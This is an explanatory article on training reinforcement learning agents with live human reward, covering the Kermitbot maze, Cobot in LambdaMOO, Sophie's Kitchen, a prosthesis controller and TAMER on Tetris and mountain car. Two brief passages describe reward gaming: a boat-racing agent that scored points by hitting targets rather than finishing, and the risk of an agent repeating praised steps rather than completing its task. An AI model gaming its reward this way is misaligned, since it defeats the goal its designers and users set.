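# Training agents with live human reward and punishment, and what goes wrong

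## How a person's approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes those rewards. In interactive shaping, a person supplies the rewards live, approving or disapproving as the agent acts, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. Since around 2000, researchers have taught simulated and physical robots, game-playing programs and a chat-room character in this way. A reward from a person does not necessarily mean the same thing as one computed by a function, and researchers still disagree about how an agent should interpret it.

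### Reward, return and value

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, recruited online workers to train a simulated robot frog, Kermitbot, to find water in a maze. The maze has 30 cells, and the shortest route from the start to the water takes 19 moves. About every 800 milliseconds, Kermitbot tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. Trainers cannot steer it and can only reward or punish it. The slash key sends reward (+1) and flashes the screen blue, while the "z" key sends punishment (−1) and flashes it red. Trainers never see these numbers, but they can press a key rapidly to send a stronger signal. They are told that the job is like training a dog, and they decide for themselves what deserves a press, such as every good move or only arrival at the water.

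Kermitbot's current cell is the state, s, and a move is an action, a. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose a move in each cell. Each key press becomes a reward, r. This is human reward, unlike environment reward, which a programmed function computes. Punishment is negative human reward.

The standard mathematical framework for such problems, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, and that the expected reward depends only on the state and the action. A cell in the maze works well enough as a state, but a trainer's presses may violate the assumption about rewards, because a trainer can reward a move in the first minute and ignore the same move in the third.

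Rewards arrive step after step, and the agent needs a way to add them up. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the move after it, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose Kermitbot is three moves from the end of its run. The trainer rewards a good turn once (+1), punishes a bump against the wall (−1) and presses the reward key three times when the robot reaches the water (+3).

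| Discount factor | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 3 | 2.53 |
| γ = 1 | 1 − 1 + 3 | 3 |

An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, so only the reward for the turn counts, and the later burst of approval at the water has no effect on the choice. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, however late it comes. Between these values, a reward counts for less the more steps away it is. From the start of the maze, a reward for the nineteenth move keeps about 15% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 83% at γ = 0.99. The length of a step also matters. Knox and Stone point to a prosthesis controller that used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value.

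The maze can be an episodic or a continuing task. An episodic task ends at certain states, such as the water, and reward stops there. In a continuing task, which never ends, Kermitbot reappears at the start after reaching the water, and any reward or punishment the trainer gives on the next trip still counts towards the return from moves on the previous one.

A return belongs to one particular run of events, and to compare moves the agent needs averages. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the expected return when the policy chooses that first action too. It is therefore the average of the action values in that state, each weighted by how often the agent takes the action. The gap between them is the advantage:

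A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that alter rewards during learning, people's feedback is closer to an advantage than to an ordinary reward, because trainers tend to reward improvement on the learner's current level. For example, Kermitbot might reach a junction where turning right has an action value of 2.53 and turning left 0.53. If it goes each way half the time, the state value is 1.53, so turning right has an advantage of +1 and turning left −1. If it then learns to turn right nine times in ten, but never comes back to this junction and behaves elsewhere as before, the action values stay the same while the state value rises to 2.33. The advantage of turning right shrinks to 0.20 because the move, though as good as before, is now only slightly better than what the robot usually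 does.

Trainers do not give feedback on every move, so many agents learn a reward model, which predicts the feedback a person would give. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes GUIDE, a system in which a person can send any value from −1 to 1 and a reward model supplies the feedback after the person leaves.

People also take time to react, so the agent needs a way to decide which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to, a problem called credit assignment. In the maze, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. A press 0.2 seconds into a new move therefore counts four-fifths towards the previous move and one-fifth towards the new one.

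### What the algorithm maximizes and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone judge Kermitbot by two separate objectives. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, here reaching the water as fast as possible. The learning objective is what the agent's algorithm maximizes, which is the return from human reward at whatever discount factor the designer chose. The agent has access only to the trainer's presses, not to the task objective, so it can score perfectly on its learning objective and still fail the task.

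A trainer might give no feedback until Kermitbot reaches the water and then reward it heavily. With a discount factor (γ) of 0, only immediate reward counts, and that is zero for every move except those right beside the water. Everywhere else, no move is better than any other by the learning objective, so the robot could wander for an hour without making a mistake by that measure. With γ = 0.99 and an algorithm good enough to work out the best policy, the same feedback would send it straight to the water, because the reward at the end would raise the value of the cells leading up to it.

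The designer's choice of γ largely determines what the trainer has to do. At γ = 0, the trainer's presses must show which move is right in each part of the maze, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage. In exchange, the designer's problem becomes easier, because learning to act reduces to predicting a label for each move. This is supervised learning, which has older and better tools.

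At γ = 1, the trainer could convey only the goal and leave the route to the agent, for instance by giving 0 for the move that reaches the water and −1 for every other move. An agent that has learned the goal may find a shorter path than the trainer knows, or a way round when something blocks the usual one. But this works only if the behaviour the trainer wants earns the highest total reward, and someone pressing keys by feel has no particular reason to track the total.

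Knox and Stone argue that the designer should choose a discount factor that suits the reward people actually give, rather than rely on trainers to adapt to the algorithm. They acknowledge that people adapt to the agent they are training and that instructions help, but they suspect that some intuitively appealing algorithms do not fit human training even after practice.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

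The word "shaping" came from animal training. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) traces the practice to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill, controlling its reinforcement by hand. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article on how to teach animals. In one of the article's examples, a trainer teaches a dog to hold its head high by sighting a horizontal line on the far wall, reinforcing the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and after a while picking a higher line. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives the usual definition of shaping as "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response".

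In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding a bonus to a programmed reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write this as R′ = R + F, where R is the environment reward and F the bonus. The designer of a maze might give a small bonus for each step towards the water, so that the agent has some guidance before it first reaches the goal by chance.

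Adding a poorly chosen bonus to an agent's reward can change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that the best policy stays the same if every state s has a score, or potential, Φ(s), and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

Such a bonus supplements a goal that a programmer has already written down. In Skinner's procedure, the trainer has the goal in mind and keeps raising the standard for earning food. A head height that earned food in the first minute earns nothing later, so a learner that treated food as a fixed function of head height would find its data contradictory. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used "shaping" in Skinner's sense and deliberately kept the person's signal separate from environment reward. They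 also guessed, without testing it, that trainers of software agents raise their standards as the agent improves. Other writers use the term more loosely, and Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, apply it to every method of building a person's advice into the learning process.

### Why use a person at all

One reason to use a live trainer is that reward functions are hard to write for realistic tasks. For a maze, −1 for each step and +1 at the goal will do. In a realistic setting, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi explain, the designer has to foresee every obstacle the agent might meet and decide how to trade one goal against another, and usually ends up testing and rewriting the function many times. They cite a boat-racing agent that earned the highest reward by hitting special targets along the course instead of heading for the finish. A person watching the boat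 could disapprove of this behavior without having foreseen it.

Demonstration avoids the programming but takes skill. Some robots have more moving parts than a person can control through a simple interface, and flying a helicopter, even in simulation, takes an expert. To give verbal advice, a trainer has to know what went wrong, and often a trainer knows only that something did. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone argue that judging behaviour is easier for the trainer than programming, demonstration or advice. Someone who can't land a helicopter can often still tell a good landing from a bad one. The trainer has to watch the agent, judge its behaviour and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number, either by pressing a button or by saying "good" or "bad".

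They also hoped for practical gains. An agent with a teacher might need far fewer trials, which matters when a trial can end with a car hitting a barrier. Ordinary users could teach the behaviour they preferred and change their minds later. Each of these benefits still needed testing. Five years later, Knox and Stone were still only speculating that giving reward takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating a task.

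The simplicity also has a drawback, because a number doesn't show why the trainer gave it. When the trainer presses the slash key as Kermitbot turns right, they may be approving of the turn, the robot's general progress, or the fact that it has stopped walking into walls.

### Four readings of one key press

The designer must decide what the press means before an algorithm can use it. Najar and Chetouani sort existing methods partly by whether they treat feedback as reward, as information about the value of an action, or as a direct influence on the policy. They also count a person's preferences between whole stretches of behaviour as evaluative feedback. The same press, made as Kermitbot turns right at a junction, can be interpreted in four ways.

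- As reward to accumulate, it adds 1 to a total that the agent tries to make as large as possible, along with whatever the trainer may send later.
- TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, takes it as a judgement to predict, in which the trainer has already weighed the consequences of the turn, so the agent simply picks the move that it expects the trainer to rate highest.
- COACH, an algorithm from 2017, takes it as a comment on current behaviour, meaning that the turn was better than what Kermitbot usually does at that junction, and the presses may well stop once turning right has become routine.
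- A press can also be one side of a comparison, informative only next to the trainer's opinion of some other behaviour, and systems built on pairwise comparisons ask for that directly by showing a person two clips and recording which is better.

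## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, where human reward was treated as ordinary reward

The simplest way to use a trainer's key press is to treat it as reward to accumulate, because a standard algorithm then needs no changes. Two research groups did this in the 2000s, one with a character in an online chat world and the other with a simulated cook. The agents learned, but people did not give reward the way a reward function does.

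### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users wander through the rooms of a mansion, talk, and type verbs such as "hug", which everyone present sees as actions. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. At first it only kept statistics on who did what to whom, answered questions about those statistics, and replied when someone spoke to it. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to let it start conversations itself. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gave a fuller account.

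Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two people it had never seen interact. Four actions raised sports or politics as a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss it or by quoting a sentence from that section of the *Boston Globe*. The other two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might type "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot made its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation.

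The state was a set of numbers that Cobot kept for each user. They covered how active the user was, how many of the user's usual companions were present, what kinds of verbs had been used recently, how busy the room was, which room it was, and whether there had been recent roll calls. Another number was always 1 while the user was present, which let the algorithm learn preferences that didn't depend on the rest of the state.

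Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted verbs people already used on one another, so a hug was a small reward and a spanking a small punishment. It credited all feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken last, and the algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, as it would with any reward. This led to mistakes because Cobot still replied automatically when people spoke to it. A user who hugged Cobot for a witty reply was rewarding the last action it had chosen on its own.

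People wanted different things from Cobot, so Isbell and colleagues had it learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. A single shared policy would have let the most active trainers decide for everyone. If the state had also recorded which of some 250 people were present, there would have been far too many states to learn about from fewer than 700 training examples a month.

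In five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and about one in twenty (3,171) drew feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. For most users the policy stayed close to random choice, as expected with so little data. But "User M" gave feedback on 594 actions, and M's policy came to choose roll calls with probability 0.99. "User S", who gave feedback on 69, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and S's policy chose them with probability 0.38, against 0.11 for random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards either user's tastes when that user came in, and became more varied again when they left. A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O, for instance, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a later study with a physical robot, credits Cobot's developers with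 showing that human reward could personalize an agent.

Rising average reward is normally the sign that a reinforcement learning agent is succeeding, but Cobot's average reward fell. The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, so the drop in reward doesn't necessarily mean that people disliked what Cobot was learning. Feedback fell even for Users M and S, whose policies closely matched their preferences. Isbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Tastes change, and in LambdaMOO a new feature that delights people at first can later irritate them. Satisfied users also stop rewarding every correct action or punishing the occasional mistake. The records of two users aren't enough to determine how much each reason contributed.

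Both are a problem for an algorithm that treats feedback as ordinary reward, because it counts silence as zero. A roll call that used to earn +1 and now earns nothing looks worse than before, even if the user is still happy with it. Cobot's task probably limited the harm. There was no goal to reach, and a good action was simply one that somebody present liked, so an agent could do well without planning ahead.

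### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used a cooking game that requires planning to test whether people give the rewards a standard algorithm needs. The trainer teaches Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To make the cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

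The trainer drags the mouse up to make a green bar, for a reward of up to +1, or down to make a red one, for a punishment of up to −1. Sophie keeps acting while the trainer does this. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) also describes a small reward from the environment. Disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven give −1 and restart the task, and every non-goal state gives −0.04, to encourage short sequences.

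Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of every action value, Q(s, a), and corrects it after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the action led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that gap the agent closes with each update. Sophie used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The trainer's signal enters through r, which also carries the programmed penalties.

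Suppose Sophie adds flour to the bowl and the trainer gives a reward of +0.8. Adding the step penalty of −0.04 gives r = 0.76. If the old estimate was 0 and the best next action is worth 0.4, the new estimate is 0.3 × (0.76 + 0.75 × 0.4), or about 0.32. The algorithm would have made the same correction if a function had supplied the whole 0.76. One full-strength human reward cancels 25 steps of penalty, so the trainer's reward can easily outweigh the programmed part.

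Eighteen people trained Sophie in the first experiment. Their experience with machine learning averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Thomaz and colleagues paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one taught Sophie the task, so ordinary Q-learning could learn from their rewards, even though these differed from the kind the algorithm assumes.

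On average, 69.8% of a trainer's feedback was positive. Most trainers gave more reward than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so improvement alone doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues thought that people might be encouraging Sophie as they would a human learner, and several participants said they expected positive feedback to work better. Punishment may also have seemed pointless, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it and trainers may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring them. A surplus of praise is risky for an agent that adds up rewards, because the agent can collect more reward by repeating a few well-liked steps than by finishing the cake.

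Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to tail off after reading about Cobot. The average for the whole session was 0.77 rewards or punishments per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. Many of them thought Sophie learned in stages. Q-learning can look that way to an observer because its results often show only when the agent starts again after a failure.

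The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Cobot's users were volunteers who could lose interest over five months, while Sophie's trainers were paid for the result and spent one session watching a learner that was still improving. Later experiments with Tetris looked more closely at when people stop giving feedback.

### Rewards for actions not yet taken

The game also let trainers click on an object before sending feedback, to show that the feedback was about that object. Sophie's algorithm ignored the click and treated the feedback like any other. Thomaz and colleagues had included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate. If people were commenting on what Sophie had just done, their object rewards should have been about the last object it used, but for eight people, fewer than half were. Many participants said they had been pointing out the object they wanted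 Sophie to use next.

A narrower test used the moments when Sophie faced the shelf and an empty bowl or tray was on it. Both objects start the game there, and leaving them there is not a step in baking the cake, so a positive reward for either one makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards.

Q-learning cannot use such an anticipatory reward as intended. If Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl, the update raises the value of turning to the shelf, and picking up the bowl gets no direct credit. The usual correction for human reaction time would worsen the error, because it assigns credit to even earlier actions.

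It is harder to know how common anticipatory reward was in general. The evidence comes from feedback attached to objects, and some participants said they had never understood what the object rewards meant to Sophie. Ordinary feedback had no such label, so we can't tell from the logs how much of it was also about the future. Many trainers used object rewards less as the session went on, and they told the interviewers, correctly, that these rewards "did not seem to be working".

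### Giving each message its own channel

In response, Thomaz separated guidance from reward. Trainers could now right-click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Sophie paused before each action to allow for this guidance and, if it came, chose among the actions that involved that object. Trainers still sent reward and punishment by dragging the mouse.

With guidance, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper on the experiments. Thomaz also found fewer failures and more efficient exploration of the kitchen. The benefit appeared both with ordinary players and when an expert trained 20 agents by a strict protocol. These results don't measure how much harm anticipatory rewards had done in the first version, because telling Sophie which object to use would probably have sped up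 learning even if nobody had misused the reward bar.

Another version was meant to show trainers when Sophie needed guidance. When Sophie rated several actions about equally, it looked at the object involved in each one for a second before acting, so a long series of looks signaled uncertainty. Thomaz put this version on the web and compared players who saw the gazing with players who didn't. Among those who saw it, 48% of guidance came when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 36% among the others. The share that came when Sophie had three or fewer options was 79% among those who saw the gazing and 85% among the others. (Cases with exactly three options count in both categories.) The differences are modest, but they show that trainers adjusted their teaching to what they could see of the learner.

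Two further changes addressed the surplus of praise. In one version, Sophie responded to punishment by undoing its last action where possible, such as putting down an object it had just picked up. MacQuarrie reports that trainers then felt less ignored and that Sophie learned faster. In the other, trainers could direct feedback at Sophie itself as well as at the state of the kitchen, and positive and negative feedback evened out. This suggests that some of the original praise was meant to encourage Sophie rather than to judge its cooking. MacQuarrie gives no figures for either result, so it is not clear how much of the surplus each explanation accounts for.

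Even with guidance, gazing and the separate outlet for encouragement, the Q-learning update still treated the trainer's number as ordinary reward. These additions helped people send fewer other messages through the reward signal, but the algorithm still added up whatever remained.

### A prosthetic arm

In some tasks, a trainer's approval is already close to the reward a programmer would have written. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), trained a controller for a simulated robotic arm. A myoelectric prosthesis turns electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement. Setting one up can take repeated calibration by specialists, and the researchers wanted users to adjust their prostheses themselves by approving or disapproving of the movements.

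They first recorded signals from four muscle groups in the arm of one able-bodied person, who reached out, relaxed or pulled the arm back at ten-second intervals. The controller received these signals and the current angles of the simulated wrist and elbow. Its task was to match the target posture for each movement, and every 5 milliseconds it set a speed for the joints it controlled. A trainer watched the simulated arm with the target posture superimposed on it and could press a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was otherwise 0.

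The algorithm, an actor-critic method, had two parts. The critic estimated the value of each state, V(s), and after each step it calculated how much better or worse things had gone than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor drew each joint speed at random from a bell curve and used δ to adjust the curve's centre and width. If a speed turned out better than expected, the centre moved towards it. As the critic's predictions improved, the curve usually became narrower and the arm's movements steadier.

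Pilarski and colleagues trained each joint separately before combining them. They made the signal from each press fade over the following steps, because the controller did not settle on an accurate policy when the signal vanished at once. After 300,000 steps, which took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time, the arm stayed on target for most of the evaluation, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day. A controller trained for 750,000 steps on a programmed reward also stayed on target most of the time. The researchers attributed the human-trained arm's small, consistent errors above or below the target largely to the trainer's view of what was close enough.

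That programmed reward was +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. The human trainer judged much the same thing by eye, which is probably the main reason treating the presses as ordinary reward worked. Holding the right posture was the whole task, so an arm that kept receiving approval for it was doing what the trainer wanted. For Sophie, a full bowl was only a step towards a cake. The arm's task also repeated continually, so there was no finish for the agent to put off, and the discount factor made rewards more than about a second away count for little. The session was also short, so the trainer had little time to get bored.

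The study's conditions were far from those of an amputee training a limb in daily use. The muscle signals were recordings, so the trainer could judge the arm without controlling it. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) later extended the approach to a person doing both at once.

Longer use could bring back the problem Cobot had with silence. If a trainer stops rewarding a behaviour, the critic's predictions no longer match the reward that arrives, and the actor's bell curve widens so that it can look for something better. This helps when the user's needs have changed, but Pilarski and colleagues warned that prolonged inconsistency in the feedback could degrade a controller that already worked well. One remedy is to switch off learning after training, but they preferred to look for ways to keep the reward signal consistent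 when the person gives less feedback, so that the limb could go on adapting.

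## TAMER, which predicts the trainer's judgement and acts on it

An agent that counts silence as zero reward can lose good behaviour when its trainer stops pressing keys. Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, introduced an agent that ignores silence and learns to predict the feedback the trainer does give. Their longer paper the following year added a method for tasks too fast for a trainer to judge each action separately.

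### From a key press to the next action

At each step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. It adds up the presses since the previous step to get a number, h.
2. If h is not zero, it estimates which recent actions the trainer was responding to and divides the credit among them.
3. It compares h with the reward it had predicted for those actions, and adjusts its reward model to shrink the difference.
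4. It predicts the human reward for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the reward that the trainer would give for action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's prediction of it. In the simplest case, the trainer has time to judge every action and the agent keeps a separate prediction for each one. The adjustment is then

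Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate. This is Sophie's Q-learning rule with γ set to 0 and the programmed penalties removed. If the trainer gives +0.8 for adding flour to the bowl and the old prediction was 0, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the prediction to 0.24. The value of whatever Sophie could do next has dropped out of the calculation. Knox and Stone also published a recipe for turning Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. It mostly consists of taking things out: the discount factor goes to 0, random exploration stops, and the trainer's signal replaces environment reward.

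A separate prediction for each state would be useless in a game such as Tetris, where a board 10 cells wide and 20 high has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states. The trainer will never see most of them, so the agent needs a model that applies the trainer's judgement of one board to similar boards. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent used a weighted sum of a few board features, including the height of each column, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The agent described each placement of a piece by how much the placement would change those features.

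Suppose an untrained agent places a piece that creates two holes and makes the tallest column one row taller, and the trainer punishes it once (−1). If we consider only these two features, whose weights start at 0, the predicted reward is 0 and the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight on holes becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02, and the weight on height becomes −0.01. The agent now predicts −0.02 for any placement that adds one hole without raising the tallest column, and 0 for a placement that does neither, so it prefers to avoid holes anywhere on the board.

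### Why it looks no further ahead

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use checkers to explain why TAMER is myopic. A programmed reward usually stays at 0 until the game ends, so the algorithm has to work out which moves led to the result. A trainer who understands the game can punish a bad move straight away because it will lead to trouble later, even if it loses no pieces now. If that judgement already includes the move's consequences, an agent that added future rewards to it would count those consequences twice.

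*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as reward replacement, because predicted human reward takes the place of a task reward. The argument for ignoring future rewards works only if trainers can foresee the consequences of the agent's actions and base their feedback on them. Knox and colleagues offered this argument as a conjecture they had not tested experimentally.

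The predictions also don't have to match the trainer's numbers. If the trainer wants one specific policy, it is enough for the agent to rank actions as the trainer would:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If a trainer would give +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, the agent will still turn right when it predicts only +0.1 and −0.1. This helps because a person gives feedback only a limited number of times, and small updates may never bring the predictions to full size.

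Trainers often don't have one specific policy in mind. Knox and colleagues observed that trainers tend to accept a range of behaviour as good enough. The range can widen if the trainer gets bored, or narrow if the agent does better than expected. Knox and Stone therefore recommended models that update continually and can follow a changing target, so that new feedback can override old feedback.

### Silence and exploration

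The basic version makes no update when h is 0, since the trainer may have looked away, or may have finished training because the agent already behaves well. Unlike Cobot, a TAMER agent would therefore keep choosing a roll call after a satisfied user stopped rewarding it.

Ignoring silence also discards information if a trainer uses silence deliberately, for example by saying nothing whenever a move is wrong. Knox and Stone did not always ignore it. In their later maze experiments with Kermitbot, they trained the reward model on a label of 0 for any move that received no feedback.

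Most reinforcement learning agents sometimes choose actions at random to discover better ones. A TAMER agent always chooses the action with the highest prediction, but the trainer's punishments can lead it to try other actions. Suppose an agent at a junction predicts 0.3 for turning left and 0.1 for turning right. It turns left, and the trainer punishes it (−1). With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for left falls to 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.3) = 0.04, so the agent turns right the next time it reaches the junction.

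Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their experiments. They acknowledged that an agent needs some other way to explore if the trainer is unaware of an action or doesn't know how good it is. Generous praise could cause a similar problem. If the trainer keeps rewarding a passable left turn, the predicted reward for it stays high and the agent may never try turning right. This could easily happen, since Sophie's trainers gave far more reward than punishment.

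### Dividing one press among several actions

Knox and Stone's second task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley to the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. About every 150 milliseconds, the agent chooses to accelerate left, right or not at all, so it has made several more choices by the time a trainer reacts to one.

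To assign credit, Knox and Stone assume that the trainer had a single action in mind and that the time between that action and the press varies at random. An action's share of the credit is the probability that it was the target. If f is the probability density of the delay, and a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, the share is the area under f between those times:

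credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

For mountain car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. They ruled out anything shorter because people can't react that fast. A step's share of the credit is the time it spends inside this window divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive the following credit.

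| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The agent then uses these shares to average its predictions. Suppose it had predicted 0.8 for the most recent action and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the three before it. The weighted prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.175. The 0.8 has no effect because the most recent action has no share of the credit. If the trainer sent +1, the error is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825. The agent uses that error to correct the model, with larger adjustments for the features of actions that have more credit.

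Knox and Stone expected the assumption of a single target to be wrong at times, but thought the effect would be small because the credit is spread over several recent actions. The method cannot assign credit to actions that haven't happened yet, and many of Sophie's trainers seem to have been rewarding such actions. Trainers for mountain car therefore received written instructions not to reward an action they were only anticipating.

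### Tetris

The first experiment needed no such division of credit, because the Tetris agent made less than one move per second. Like other Tetris-learning programs, it chose where each piece would land from a list of legal positions and didn't have to steer the piece down. While one piece was falling, the trainer could press "p" to reward the placement of the previous piece or "n" to punish it. Repeated presses made the signal stronger.

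Nine people trained agents, five who knew artificial intelligence well and four with no background in computer science. None knew which features the agent used. They were advised that if the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, they could punish more and reward less until the right move appeared, and then reward it heavily. Each trainer did two practice runs before the one that counted, and the prize for training the agent that played best was a choice of vodka or a dinner.

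By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a human trainer.

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
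| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are forms of policy search, which tries many policies and builds on those that score best, without predicting reward or value. Both methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER, but neither had begun to improve by its hundredth game.

TAMER's early advantage over relational reinforcement learning is less clear than it looks in the table. The relational learner's developers had tried a variant that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but they rejected it because it had lost the skill by the fifth game. The comparison also counts only games played. TAMER's trainers already understood Tetris, while the other programs had to learn everything from their scores.

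Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Feedback had increased until the third game and then fallen sharply, even though the games lasted about as long as before. Because TAMER learns only when the trainer gives feedback, most agents kept the same policy from the sixth game on. Scores still varied with the random sequence of pieces, and one agent cleared 809 lines in a single game.

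Knox and Stone suspected that the agents peaked so low because they learned through small updates of a fixed size, a method that had also worked poorly for other Tetris programs. A weighted sum of these features may also have been unable to predict human reward accurately enough, even though some of the policy-search programs played very well using a similar sum. The trainers may have been another limit, since a person can see that a placement leaves a hole but may not be able to tell which of two tidy placements will turn out better hundreds of pieces later.

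### Mountain car

Nineteen people, four of them without a computer science background, trained mountain-car agents. Their instructions were to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a fast route to the goal. Each person then trained three agents for 20 episodes, each episode being one trip to the top of the hill. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice and reported results for the other two.

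TAMER was compared with two agents that used Sarsa(λ) and learned from an environment reward of −1 per step. All the agents used the same kind of weighted-sum model. Sarsa-3's settings were chosen to give the best total reward over the first three episodes, and Sarsa-20's to give the best total over the first 20. Finding these settings took at least 50 rounds of adjusting one setting at a time and testing the result. The learning curves don't include the experience from this tuning or, in TAMER's case, the trainers' practice.

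On average, TAMER agents reached the goal faster than Sarsa-3 throughout. They also beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Over all 20 episodes, TAMER agents took less total time than either Sarsa agent. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, although four people are too few to settle whether expertise matters.

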